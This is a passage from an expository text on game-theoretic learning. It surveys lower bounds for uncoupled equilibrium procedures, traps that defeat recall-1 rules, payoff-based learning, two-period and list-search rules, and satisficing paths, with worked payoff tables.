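Players need not follow better replies; they could, for example, encode their payoffs in their actions. But Hart and Mansour (2010) prove in *How long to equilibrium?* that the worst-case time for any uncoupled procedure grows exponentially with the number of players, regardless of the code they use or how fast they can compute.

An earlier version, Hart and Mansour (2007), *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, gives the exact bounds. The players must either find a pure equilibrium or correctly report that none exists. In some games with $n$ players and two actions each, they must send at least a constant times $2^n$ bits to do this.

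The proof turns a known hard problem into a game. Two people each hold a list of profiles and want to know whether the lists overlap. In the worst case, they must exchange as many bits as there are profiles. Hart and Mansour divide the players into two teams, one for each list. If the current profile is on a team's list, every member gets the highest possible payoff. Otherwise, two members play a game in which one wants their actions to match and the other wants them to differ, so one of them always wants to change actions. A profile is therefore an equilibrium exactly when it is on both lists, so players who can find an equilibrium can also determine whether the lists overlap.

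Some of these games have no pure equilibrium, so this theorem leaves open whether weakly acyclic games are easier. A second theorem gives a lower bound for acyclic games of a constant times $2^{n/2}$ bits when each player has four actions. In each period, $n$ players can reveal at most $2n$ bits through their actions, so the number of periods must also grow exponentially. With 100 players, $2^{n/2}/(2n)$ is more than five trillion, although the constant in the theorem could make the true minimum smaller.

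The bound also applies, up to constants, to rules that reach an equilibrium without announcing it. Under such a rule, each player could send one extra bit per period to report whether their action is a best reply, so everyone would know when to stop.

Hart and Mansour point out that players with payoff tables of the same exponential size can reach a correlated equilibrium with communication that grows only polynomially in $n$, so the size of the tables alone does not explain why the players need so many bits. In a correlated equilibrium, players receive possibly related signals before choosing, and none gains by departing from the action their signal recommends.

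Potential games remain hard even if the players may settle for a mixed equilibrium. Babichenko and Rubinstein prove two lower bounds for exact potential games, both of which allow the players to use randomness:

| Exact potential games | Bits needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Two players with $N$ actions each | At least of order $N^c$, for some constant $c>0$ |
| $n$ players with two actions each | At least $2^{\Omega(\sqrt n)}$, where the exponent grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt n$ |

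In outline, the two players in the construction choose points in a landscape. Each mainly wants to be close to the other, but also slightly prefers lower ground. A player who jumps far loses more from the separation than they gain from the descent, so the two have to follow the slope together. Each holds only part of the information about the height at each point, so neither can work out the slope alone.

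Exact potential games are weakly acyclic, so both bounds apply to weakly acyclic games as a class. In a two-player potential game, convergence takes time at most roughly proportional to $N$, because best replies never lead either player to the same action twice.

Learning can be slow in two-player games without a potential, even if the players accept a small error. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that any uncoupled rule that reaches an approximate, possibly mixed equilibrium in every such game needs a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as some power of $N$. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) prove in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* that dynamics converging to equilibrium exist for all nondegenerate games, but argue that computing them is probably intractable. They conjecture that an efficient rule of this kind would give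 fast algorithms for all problems in PPAD, the class that includes finding a mixed equilibrium.

### The cost of checking a game

A designer could try to avoid the problem by checking in advance that a game is weakly acyclic, but this check is also hard for large games. *On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink Equilibria* (Mirrokni and Skopalik, 2009) proves that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a compactly described game has a sink component other than a pure equilibrium, and so fails to be weakly acyclic. The result covers several kinds of games, including congestion games with players of different weights and congestion games with personal delay functions, in which players can choose combinations of resources.

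The proof constructs a game that simulates a computer with limited memory. One player's action records the computer's internal state, another's records its position on a memory tape, and others record the symbols on the tape. Further players ensure that these actions change in the right order, so that one round of better replies carries out one step of the program. If the program halts, play reaches an equilibrium, and if it runs forever, play stays in a larger sink component. Deciding whether the game is weakly acyclic therefore requires deciding whether the program halts.

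*The complexity of game dynamics* (Fabrikant and Papadimitriou, 2008), which Mirrokni and Skopalik extend, showed that deciding whether a given profile belongs to any sink component is PSPACE-hard in two classes of games. One is a model of Internet routing, and the other is games on networks in which each player's payoff depends only on their neighbours. Even a rough estimate of how often random play visits a profile in the long run can therefore be hard to compute, because it can be hard to tell whether that frequency is zero.

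These worst-case results show that no fast general test for weak acyclicity exists unless widely held beliefs about computation are wrong. A designer can still use a particular game's structure to prove that it is weakly acyclic.

### When play is fast

Knowing a game's structure can also give a useful bound on convergence time. In *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games*, Penna and Viennot (2016) study people in a network who each choose black or white and want to match as many neighbours as possible. In each period, everyone who would gain by changing colour does so with probability $p$, independently of the others. This is the random rule with inertia $1-p$.

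The potential is the number of neighbouring pairs whose colours differ. A person who changes colour alone removes at least one such pair. If two neighbours with different colours both change, they still differ, so some of the expected improvement is lost. Let Δ be the largest number of neighbours anyone has. Until play reaches an equilibrium, the expected number of differing pairs falls by at least $p(1-p\Delta)$ per period. If $p$ is below 1/Δ, the average time is therefore at most

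$$\frac{\text{initial number of differing pairs}}{p(1-p\Delta)}.$$

On a 10×10 grid there are 180 neighbouring pairs, and no player has more than four neighbours. With $p=1/8$, the average time to converge is at most 2,880 periods, even though the game has $2^{100}$ profiles. For this kind of game, the bound holds from every starting profile. Penna and Viennot also prove that $p$ must in general depend on the number of neighbours. If $p$ stays constant as networks grow, convergence can take exponentially long with high probability.

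Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017), in *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games*, prove a different kind of speed result. Their players have a probability for each action and continuously shift these probabilities towards a best reply:

$$\dot{x}\in BR(x)-x.$$

In every potential game, the distance to the set of equilibria shrinks exponentially fast from almost every starting point. In almost every potential game, the players also approach a pure equilibrium from almost every starting point.

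Suppose driver 1 starts certain to keep left, while driver 2 keeps left with probability 0.1. At first, each shifts towards the other's side. After about 0.59 units of time, driver 2's probability of keeping left reaches 1/2, while driver 1's is still 0.56. From then on, both shift towards the left, and the probability that each keeps right falls by 63% per unit of time. If driver 2 had started certain to keep right, both would have reached 1/2 together and could have stayed at this mixed equilibrium for any length of time. The words "almost every" exclude such starting points.

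This exponential rate means that the distance at time $t$ is at most $c\,e^{-t}$, where $c$ depends on the game and the starting point. Because $c$ may be enormous, the rate is compatible with long delays in hard congestion games. The theorem covers typical starting points but gives no single time bound that holds for all of them.

Other results describe typical games, with payoffs drawn at random. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) studies play in which all players switch to best replies at once, without inertia. It proves that two players with enough actions quickly enter a cycle of length two, like the drivers who keep swapping sides. In simulations with three or more players, play quickly reached a pure equilibrium with high probability. Both findings also held outside potential games when the players' payoffs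 were sufficiently correlated.

Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, study two players who take turns choosing best replies. If each has $N$ actions and all payoffs are independent, the longest cycle typically has length of order $\sqrt N$. With 10,000 actions each, the game has 100 million profiles, but the longest cycle is typically on the order of 100 moves. If the players share the same random payoffs, the only cycles are pure equilibria.

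Hart and Mansour construct a probability distribution over $n$-player games with two actions per player for which any uncoupled procedure needs, on average, a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to $2^n$, so random payoffs do not always make a game easy. They chose the distribution to be difficult, so we can infer little from this average about games whose payoffs are drawn independently.

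## Games on which simple uncoupled rules fail

Hart and Mas-Colell prove in their 2006 paper that no uncoupled, stationary rule with recall 1 makes play settle at a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in every game that has one. Recall 1 means that players remember only the last period. The rules described so far can find an equilibrium in the weakly acyclic games they are designed for, but a rule that worked in every game with a pure equilibrium would remove the need to check the game first.

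The theorem applies however the players calculate or randomise, as long as each player's choice depends only on their own payoff function and the last action profile. For example, they may make better replies or jump to actions that lower their payoffs.

### Why satisfied players must stay put

A player is satisfied if their current action is a best reply, and dissatisfied otherwise. Suppose some rule of this kind works in every game with a pure equilibrium, and that player 1 is satisfied at profile $a$.

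1. Keep player 1's payoff function, but change the other players' payoff functions so that $a$ becomes the only pure equilibrium.
2. In the changed game, play must settle at $a$. The players remember one period and ignore the date, so the probability of leaving $a$ is the same every time. If it were positive, play would leave $a$ again and again and never settle. It must therefore be zero, which means that player 1 repeats their action with certainty.
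3. In the original game, player 1 has the same payoff function and sees the same profile. Since the rule is uncoupled, player 1 must repeat their action there too. $\square$

If best replies are unique, step 1 is always possible. We can give each of the other players a payoff of 1 for their action in $a$ and 0 for any other action. Those actions are then best for them whatever anyone else does, and player 1 has only one best reply to them, so the equilibrium is unique. If player 1 has several best replies, this change may create several equilibria, and we have to look for a more careful change.

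The same change of payoffs shows that a dissatisfied player must have some chance of moving. If player 1 is dissatisfied at $a$ but never moves, nobody leaves $a$ in the changed game, even though $a$ is not an equilibrium of that game.

In *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics*, Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues (2014) use Hart and Mas-Colell's argument to compare other rules with random search, in which satisfied players repeat their actions and each dissatisfied player picks any of their actions with equal probability, as the two drivers did when they tossed coins to get past each other. When best replies are unique, any rule that works in all games of a given size must keep satisfied players where they are. Random search can make every move that such a rule can make, so it can follow the same route to equilibrium. Therefore, if random search fails in some game of that size, no rule of this kind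 works in all of them.

### A trap for two players

Hart and Mas-Colell use this game, in which player 1 picks the row:

| | Column α | Column β | Column γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row α | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Row β | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Row γ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

When neither player chooses γ, player 1 wants their actions to match and player 2 wants them to differ. A player gets 0 for choosing γ against α or β, and 1 whenever the opponent chooses γ. The only pure equilibrium is (γ,γ).

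Better replies go round the four profiles without γ:

$$(\alpha,\alpha)\to(\alpha,\beta)\to(\beta,\beta)\to(\beta,\alpha)\to(\alpha,\alpha).$$

At each of the four profiles, the dissatisfied player gets 0 and would also get 0 by switching to γ, so no better reply leads outside these profiles. They form a sink component, so the game is not weakly acyclic.

This rules out convergence only when players must gain from every move. Under random search, player 2 may jump from (α,α) to (α,γ), which leaves player 2's payoff unchanged but puts play one move from the equilibrium. Player 1 then gets 1 from any action, so player 1 could move to γ without losing anything, and that would end the search.

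But player 1 must not make that move. Suppose that player 2's payoffs at (α,γ) and (γ,α) were both 2. Player 2 would then want γ against α, and α against either β or γ, so (α,γ) would be the only pure equilibrium. A rule that let player 1 leave (α,γ) would fail in this game, and player 1 cannot tell it apart from the original because player 1's own payoffs are the same in both. Similar changes work at the other three profiles where exactly one player chooses γ.

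The players never reach the equilibrium (γ,γ) unless they start there. If neither player is using γ, one of them is satisfied and keeps the same action, so at most one can switch to γ. If exactly one player is using γ, the other is satisfied with any action and so doesn't switch to γ.

A rule can still succeed in this game if it fails in others. If both players always choose γ, they reach the equilibrium in one period, but the same rule fails in most other games. The difficulty comes from requiring the rule to also stay at the equilibria of other games in which one of the players has the same payoffs, not from anything in this payoff table that makes its equilibrium especially hard to reach.

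### A trap without tied best replies

The two-player trap depends on ties, since a player facing γ is satisfied with anything. Hart and Mas-Colell's other example has three players and no tied best replies. It extends a game that Jordan introduced in 1993, in which three players sit in a ring and each tries to choose a different action from the player before them. Player 1 comes after player 3. Each player can choose α, β or γ, and the payoffs are as follows:

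| Players choosing γ | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| None | 4 for each player whose action differs from that of the player before them, 0 for the others |
| One | 1 for the player choosing γ, and 3 each for the other two if their actions differ or 2 each if they match |
| Two | 0 for everyone |
| All three | 6 for everyone |

Each player always has a unique best reply. If neither of the other players chooses γ, the best reply is whichever of α and β the preceding player did not choose. If exactly one of them chooses γ, the best reply is whichever of α and β the remaining player did not choose. If both choose γ, the best reply is γ. The only pure equilibrium is (γ,γ,γ). When nobody chooses γ, three players in a ring cannot all differ from their neighbours using only α and β, so somebody gains by changing action. Somebody also gains by changing action when one or two players choose γ.

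Suppose that play starts at (α,β,α). Players 2 and 3 each get 4 and are satisfied. Player 1 matches player 3, gets 0 and is the only one who can move. A switch to β leads to (β,β,α), where player 2 is the only dissatisfied player. If players keep choosing best replies, play goes round six profiles:

$$\begin{aligned}&(\alpha,\beta,\alpha)\to(\beta,\beta,\alpha)\to(\beta,\alpha,\alpha)\\&\to(\beta,\alpha,\beta)\to(\alpha,\alpha,\beta)\to(\alpha,\beta,\beta)\to(\alpha,\beta,\alpha).\end{aligned}$$

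Player 1 could also switch from α to γ at the start, which raises player 1's payoff from 0 to 1. At (γ,β,α), players 2 and 3 get 3 each, and either would get less by moving alone, so once again only player 1 can move. Whatever player 1 does next, players 2 and 3 are still using β and α.

The same happens wherever one player uses α and another uses β. Exactly one player is then dissatisfied, and after that player moves, at least one player still uses α and at least one uses β. Play can visit six profiles without γ and six with a single γ, but never a profile with two. These twelve profiles form a sink component, since better replies can reach all of them from any one of them. Play also stays within them when players are willing to make moves that do not raise their own payoffs.

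At each of the 14 profiles outside both the trap and the equilibrium, all three players are dissatisfied, so under random search each of the 27 profiles is equally likely to come next. One of the 27 is the equilibrium and twelve are in the trap. Players who start at one of the 14 therefore eventually reach the equilibrium with probability 1/13 and fall into the trap with probability 12/13.

The long-run frequencies of action profiles in the trap do not approximate a mixed equilibrium either. Hart and Mas-Colell report that the game has two mixed equilibria. In one, each player chooses α or β with equal probability. In the other, each chooses γ with probability 1/2 and α and β with probability 1/4 each. All three players would choose α together, or β together, in 1/4 of periods at the first equilibrium and 1/32 at the second, but they never do so in the trap.

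### Why two players can escape

Hart and Mas-Colell had to use ties between best replies in their two-player example, because random search always succeeds in a two-player game with unique best replies and at least one pure equilibrium, even if the game is not weakly acyclic.

To prove this, let $(e_1,e_2)$ be a pure equilibrium, and suppose play is at a profile $(a_1,a_2)$ that is not an equilibrium. At least one player is dissatisfied, say player 2.

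1. With positive probability, player 2 picks $e_2$ while player 1 repeats $a_1$. If $a_1=e_1$, play has reached the equilibrium.
2. If not, player 1 is now dissatisfied, because the only best reply to $e_2$ is $e_1$. With positive probability, player 1 picks $e_1$ while player 2 repeats $e_2$, and play reaches the equilibrium.

If the players have $k_1$ and $k_2$ actions, each step has probability at least $1/(k_1k_2)$. From any profile, play therefore reaches an equilibrium within two periods with probability at least $1/(k_1k_2)^2$, and the usual block argument shows that it does so eventually with probability 1. Satisfied players never move, so play then stays there. $\square$

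Here once more is the game with a pure equilibrium that better replies can miss:

| | Column L | Column C | Column R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row T | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row M | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Players who make only better replies never leave the four profiles at the lower right, with or without inertia. Under random search, the column player may jump from (M,C) to (M,L), giving up a payoff of 1 and getting 0. The row player's only best reply to L is T, so both players are now dissatisfied. Both then pick at random and land on (T,L) with probability 1/9. From anywhere on the cycle, players using random search take 24 periods on average to reach the equilibrium. Payoff-based players using simple experimentation with ε = 0.01 needed about 90,000 periods.

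Step 2 of the proof fails in the game with α, β and γ because, when one player picks γ, the other is satisfied with whatever action they are already playing and never completes the move.

Random search also converges to a pure Nash equilibrium in every weakly acyclic game, for the same reason as the random rule with inertia. In a game that is not weakly acyclic, better-reply rules that move one player at a time fail from at least some starting points, but other uncoupled rules can still succeed. The success of random search depends on whether dissatisfied players can reach an equilibrium by switching to any actions they like.

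Simple uncoupled rules can also reach a pure equilibrium in some three-player games that are not weakly acyclic. One example is Fabrikant and colleagues' game with a nine-step cycle. At (0,1,0), player 3 is dissatisfied and may switch to action 1, which leads to (0,1,1). No player is satisfied there, so all three pick at random and land on the equilibrium (1,1,1) with probability 1/27.

Players cannot escape the twelve-profile trap this way, because each jump leaves the other two players satisfied. Johnston and colleagues point out that such traps are rare in large games, since they require neighbouring profiles at which all players but one are satisfied.

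### Which sizes of game have traps

Jaggard and colleagues work out, for every number of players and actions, whether some uncoupled, stationary rule with recall 1 works in all games of that size that have a pure equilibrium:

| Players | Actions | Does a rule exist if ties are allowed? | Does a rule exist if best replies are unique? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Two for at least one player | Yes | Yes |
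| Two | At least three each | No | Yes |
| Three | Two for at least one player | No | Yes |
| Three | At least three each | No | No |
| Four or more | At least two each | No | No |

Random search works wherever the answer is yes. A "no" means that every rule fails in at least one game of that size.

With two players, ties do no harm if player 1 has only two actions. The proof follows random search through four situations, depending on whether player 1's current action belongs to some pure equilibrium:

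| Player 1's action | Player 1 | What may happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to an equilibrium | Satisfied | Play is already at an equilibrium, or player 2 is dissatisfied and jumps to one |
| Belongs to none | Dissatisfied | Player 1 switches to the other action, which must belong to an equilibrium, and is then satisfied |
| Belongs to none | Satisfied | Player 2 must be dissatisfied and moves to a best reply, which leaves player 1 dissatisfied |
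| Belongs to an equilibrium | Dissatisfied | Player 1 switches to the other action and is then satisfied |

Play can reach an equilibrium within four periods from any situation. The proof uses the fact that a dissatisfied player with two actions becomes satisfied by switching if the other player doesn't move. With a third action, the player may switch and still be dissatisfied.

With three players, ties can create a trap even if everyone has two actions. Jaggard and colleagues' example is almost the same as the earlier game of two coins and a switch. While the switch is on, player 1 wants the coins to match and player 2 wants them to differ. While it is off, both want heads. In the earlier game, player 3 always preferred "off". Now player 3 gets 1 for "on" whatever the coins show, and 1 for "off" only if both show heads:

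| Coins of players 1 and 2 | Payoffs with the switch off | Payoffs with the switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Heads, tails | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Tails, heads | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Tails, tails | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (heads, heads, off). If the switch starts on, player 3 has no reason to change it, and the other two players keep cycling through the four coin profiles. Player 3 could end the cycle without lowering their own payoff by turning the switch off when both coins show heads.

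Again, a rule that allows this fails in another game. Suppose players 1 and 2 both want heads while the switch is on, and player 1 wants tails while it is off. Then (heads, heads, on) is the only pure equilibrium, so player 3 must keep the switch on there. At the other three coin profiles, "on" is player 3's only best reply, so player 3 must keep it on there too. The switch therefore never goes off under any rule that works in all games of this size.

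No such trap exists if best replies are unique and one of the three players has only two actions. Jaggard and colleagues' proof, in outline, treats the other two players as one. While the two-action player keeps the same action, the other two play a two-player game with unique best replies. Unless one of them has an action that is always best, random search can take the pair from any profile that is not an equilibrium of this smaller game to any other profile. The pair then behaves like one player who is satisfied only at an equilibrium of the smaller game, so the proof for two players applies. The case in which a player has an action that is always best needs a separate check.

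This result covers the earlier game of a machine with two operators and a supervisor, where players can reach the equilibrium by moving simultaneously but not by making better replies one at a time.

A game with four players and two actions each can have a trap without ties. In an example from Jaggard and colleagues, players 3 and 4 each choose left or right and only want to match each other. Players 1 and 2 each choose heads or tails. Player 1 always wants to match player 2. Player 2 wants to match player 1 unless players 3 and 4 both choose left, in which case player 2 wants to differ. The pure equilibria are the two profiles in which players 3 and 4 choose right and players 1 and 2 match. The paper lists only one of them, but this does not affect the argument.

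If both drivers start on the left, they are satisfied and stay there, while players 1 and 2 keep changing their coins. Everyone could be satisfied if the drivers moved to the right. But the drivers have unique best replies, so a rule that works in all games of this size cannot let them move.

Larger games are no easier for random search. Jaggard and colleagues show that if it worked for some number of players, it would also work for fewer, since they could pretend there were extra players who never wanted to move. When ties are allowed, the same argument applies to the number of actions, since players can pretend that someone has an extra copy of an existing action.

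The positive results all depend on randomness. Suppose two drivers follow a deterministic rule that works in all games of their size. A dissatisfied driver must switch to the other side, so two drivers who block each other switch together forever. Jaggard and colleagues prove that deterministic rules with recall 1 fail for every number of players and actions.

### When players see only their own payoffs

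One more period of memory is enough to overcome the traps if players can see each other's actions, but payoff-based players can fail even with unlimited memory. Babichenko proved in 2012 that no payoff-based rule makes play settle with probability 1 at a pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one, even if players remember every action they have taken and every payoff they have received. Ties do not explain this result, since games with ties make up a negligible share of all games.

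Suppose, for example, that a commuter's main road has taken 30 minutes every day for a month, and the side road took 40 minutes when the commuter last tried it. Other drivers may have changed their routes since then, so the side road might now take only 20. If the commuter tries it again and it takes 40 minutes, the delay may be due to someone else experimenting that day. Continuing to try the side road prevents play from settling, but stopping may mean giving up a better reply.

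This is not a proof, because a little more information makes settling possible. According to Talebi, Babichenko also found a rule that makes play settle in all generic games if the players know how many players there are, or if each has their own place in an agreed order. In almost all games, a player gets a different payoff at every profile. If a player repeats an action and the payoff changes, someone else must have changed their action, so players can send each other messages through their actions without seeing one another's actions directly.

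Talebi's overview gives the following results for payoff-based rules:

| What players know besides their own actions and payoffs | Can play settle forever in all generic games with a pure equilibrium? | Can play be at equilibrium for any chosen share of the time below 100% in all those games? | Can it do so when ties are allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Yes | Only with two players |
| The number of players, or their own number | Yes | Yes | Not in all games |

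The theorem of Marden and colleagues on simple experimentation is consistent with Babichenko's, because it shows only that play is very likely to be at equilibrium in any particular late period. Babichenko's theorem also concerns rules that must work in almost all games with a pure equilibrium, so by itself it does not rule out a payoff-based rule that makes play settle in every generic weakly acyclic game.

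The impossibility does not extend to approximate equilibria, which may be mixed. Babichenko gives a payoff-based rule that converges with probability 1 to a Nash ε-equilibrium, where no player can gain more than ε by changing their behaviour. (Here ε is an amount of payoff, not an experimentation rate.) Suppose two drivers each keep left 99% of the time and right 1% of the time. Each gets 0.9802 on average and could get 0.99 by always keeping left, so they are at an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.01 even though both are still experimenting. Players who keep experimenting like this cannot stay at a pure equilibrium, because a single experiment can move play away from it.

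Ties cause a more serious problem for payoff-based players, because the player who has to move may have no way of learning that a move is needed. An example is the game with two coins and a switch, changed so that player 3, who controls the switch, always gets 0. In one version, both coin players want heads when the switch is off, but when it is on, one wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. In a second version, the switch settings are reversed. Every pure equilibrium therefore has the switch off in the first version and on in the second.

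Player 3's payoff is always zero in both versions, so player 3 must choose "off" with the same probabilities in both. If the switch is off more than half the time in one version, it is also off more than half the time in the other, which has no equilibrium with the switch off. No payoff-based rule can therefore keep play at equilibrium more than half the time in both versions. This remains true even if player 3 knows how many players there are.

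Neither version is weakly acyclic, because player 3 never gains from moving the switch and the other two cannot reach an equilibrium without that move.

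## What longer memory and freer search achieve

If players remember only the last period, a satisfied player has to stay put in case the current profile is an equilibrium, even when this prevents play from reaching one. A second period of memory solves this problem, because players can wait to test a profile until everyone has played it twice in a row. Satisfied players then have to stay put only after such a repetition and can move freely the rest of the time.

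### The two-period rule

Hart and Mas-Colell give each player the following rule:

- If all players have just repeated their actions and yours is a best reply, play it again.
- Otherwise, pick any of your actions with equal probability.

They prove that play then settles with probability 1 at a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. The game need not be weakly acyclic, and tied best replies do no harm. The state of the process is the last two profiles, and every state belongs to one of four classes:

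| Class | Last two profiles | What may happen next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same equilibrium twice | Everyone repeats their action forever |
| 2 | Two different profiles, the later one an equilibrium | Everyone picks at random, and they may all repeat the equilibrium, which leads to class 1 |
| 3 | Two different profiles, the later one not an equilibrium | Everyone picks at random, and they may land on an equilibrium, which leads to class 2 |
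| 4 | The same profile twice, not an equilibrium | At least one player is dissatisfied, picks at random and may change action, which leads to class 2 or 3 |

From any state, play can therefore reach class 1 within three periods with positive probability. Since there are finitely many states, it does so eventually with probability 1. $\square$

In the three-player game with the twelve-profile trap, the players now reach the equilibrium in about 775 periods on average. Hart and Mas-Colell credit Aniol Llorente with showing that one player needs to remember only one period, as long as all the others remember two.

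The rule is slow in larger games. Suppose ten players have two actions each and there is one equilibrium. In nearly every period all ten pick at random, so they play the equilibrium about once in 1,024 periods. They settle there only if they happen to play it again in the next period, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. The average wait is therefore about $1{,}024^2$ periods, or roughly a million.

This is true even if each player has one action that is always better. Under the random rule with inertia, players reach equilibrium in that game in fewer than five periods on average, because they use their payoffs to choose their next actions. Under the two-period rule, they use their payoffs only to test a profile they have already repeated. Until they settle, each player uses the worse action about half the time.

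Players could avoid some of this delay by favouring the action they have just used, since the proof holds for any choice probabilities that give every action a positive probability. If each of the ten players repeats their last action with probability 0.95, they confirm an equilibrium on about 60% of visits instead of one in 1,024, although they also move more slowly from one profile to the next.

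### Searching from a list

Players with a little more memory can search without any randomness. Jaggard and colleagues give a deterministic rule with three periods of recall that works in every game with a pure equilibrium. The players agree in advance on an order for all the profiles, with the first following the last. They then use repetition to keep their place in the list:

1. If the last two profiles were the same, that profile is the current candidate. Each player plays a best reply to it, keeping their action if it already is one.
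2. If the players repeated a profile and then played a different one, somebody rejected the candidate. Everyone moves on to the next profile in the list.
3. In any other case, everyone repeats the last profile, which makes it the new candidate.

Suppose the two drivers go through the action pairs in the order (Left, Left), (Left, Right), (Right, Right), (Right, Left), and have played (Left, Right) three times. Both want to switch, so they play (Right, Left). Each sees that someone rejected (Left, Right), so they move on to the next pair, (Right, Right). They repeat it, find that both are satisfied, and stay there.

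Rejecting a candidate takes at most three periods, so ten players with two actions each need at most about 3,070 periods. They are hundreds of times faster than players using the random two-period rule, who keep no record of what they have tested. But they must know how many players and actions there are and agree on a numbering. The rule works from any history, so players need not agree on a starting point, and the rule recovers if something disrupts play.

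If every player has at least four actions, two periods of recall are enough. Jaggard and colleagues arrange each player's actions in a circle and order the list of profiles so that moving to the next one takes each player at most one step forward. A player who is dissatisfied with a candidate moves one step back. Suppose the candidate is (2,3) and only player 2 is dissatisfied. The players then play (2,2), see that player 2 has stepped back, and move on to (2,4), the profile after (2,3). Player 2 has now moved two steps forward, so everyone can tell that (2,4) is a new candidate. With only three actions, two steps forward would look the same as one step back.

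Extra actions never make the problem easier for random rules with one period of recall, but they give players more ways to signal under deterministic rules with two periods of recall. Jaggard and colleagues conjecture that for some sizes of game, no such deterministic rule works.

### Satisficing paths

Longer memory works partly because it lets satisfied players move. Another approach keeps one period of memory and gives more freedom only to dissatisfied players, as random search does. *Generalizing Better Response Paths and Weakly Acyclic Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and colleagues, 2024) defines the class of games in which this is enough to reach a pure equilibrium. At each step of a satisficing path, satisfied players keep their actions, while any number of dissatisfied players may switch to any action, even a worse one. A game is generalised weakly acyclic if a satisficing path leads from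 every profile to a pure equilibrium.

Every better-reply path is also a satisficing path, so every weakly acyclic game is also generalised weakly acyclic. In the expanded version of the paper, Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that random search settles at a pure equilibrium with probability 1 from every starting point if and only if the game is generalised weakly acyclic. If some profile has no satisficing path to an equilibrium, players who start there can never reach one. Otherwise, the usual block argument shows that they reach one with probability 1.

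Their example of a game outside the class is the two-player trap of Hart and Mas-Colell with the actions renamed. A small change brings it into the class. Let player 1, who picks the row, get 0 instead of 1 for playing α or β against γ:

| | Column α | Column β | Column γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row α | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row β | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row γ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Better replies still cycle through the four profiles that don't include γ. But suppose play is at (α,β), where only player 1 is dissatisfied. Player 1 switches to β, which leaves player 2 dissatisfied at (β,β). Player 2 then jumps to γ and still gets 0. In the original game, player 1 would now be satisfied with any action. Here, player 1 gets 0 but could get 1 by playing γ, so player 1 may also switch, taking play to (γ,γ).

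This is an instance of a theorem by Yongacoglu and colleagues that a two-player game is generalised weakly acyclic if it has a pure equilibrium $(e_1,e_2)$ at which $e_1$ is player 1's only best reply to $e_2$. If player 2 is dissatisfied, the earlier argument for two players with unique best replies still applies. Player 2 switches to $e_2$, and player 1 then switches to $e_1$ if not already playing it.

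That leaves profiles where only player 1 is dissatisfied. If some action of player 1 would make player 2 dissatisfied, player 1 can switch to it, which leads back to the first case. If no action would, player 1 can simply choose a best reply, and both players are satisfied. $\square$

With more players, a strict equilibrium is not enough. Yongacoglu and colleagues also require that when some players hold their equilibrium actions fixed, the smaller game among the others has only one pure equilibrium, in which they play their equilibrium actions too. The remaining players then can't all be satisfied until they all play those actions, so they can switch one at a time. The three-player trap violates this condition because if player 1 holds γ, the other two can settle on α and β, where each gets 3 and neither wants to move.

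Yongacoglu and colleagues also show that a strict equilibrium in every such smaller game is not enough if some of these games have several equilibria. In their three-player counterexample, the only pure equilibrium of the full game gives every player a payoff of 9 and no other profile gives any player more than 1, yet satisficing paths from some profiles never reach it. Symmetric games, where all players have the same actions and play the same role, are generalised weakly acyclic whenever they have a pure equilibrium.

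The idea also extends to stochastic games. In one example, two players choose policies for a game with two states, and each tries to keep their discounted cost low. When play starts in the first state, each player's equilibrium cost is 0. Better replies can cycle through four policy profiles, at each of which one player's cost is 16 and the other's is 17. A satisficing path leads from this cycle to the equilibrium in two moves. First, the player with a cost of 17 switches to their equilibrium policy, which raises both costs to 18. The other player then switches to their own equilibrium policy, which lowers both costs to 0.

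To learn such games, Yongacoglu and colleagues change the Q-learning algorithm of Arslan and Yüksel so that dissatisfied players may adopt any policy, not only those that appear nearly best. The three guarantees for different phase lengths then hold in every generalised weakly acyclic game. But choosing policies at random becomes impractical as games grow. In the earlier example with 59,049 policies per player, two dissatisfied players who both draw new policies have about a 1 in 3.5 billion chance of reaching a particular equilibrium, and each attempt takes a whole learning phase.

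### Trial and error with moods

Players who see only their own payoffs can also benefit from freer search. Talebi names trial-and-error learning and regret testing as two well-known rules for such players.

In Young's trial-and-error learning, each player has a baseline action and a baseline payoff, as in simple experimentation, and also a mood:

| Mood | What the player does | What happens next |
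|---|---|---|
| Content | Plays the baseline action, but experiments with probability ε | Adopts an experiment that pays more. If the payoff changes without an experiment, becomes hopeful after a rise and watchful after a fall |
| Hopeful | Plays the baseline action | If the payoff is still higher, becomes content with the higher payoff as the new baseline |
| Watchful | Plays the baseline action | If the payoff is still lower, becomes discontent. If it has recovered, becomes content |
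| Discontent | Picks actions at random | Eventually accepts one and becomes content, sooner if it pays well |

The moods help players respond differently to brief and lasting changes. Here again is the game that defeated simple experimentation, with an equilibrium that pays each player only 1:

| | Column L | Column C | Column R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row M | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
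| Row B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

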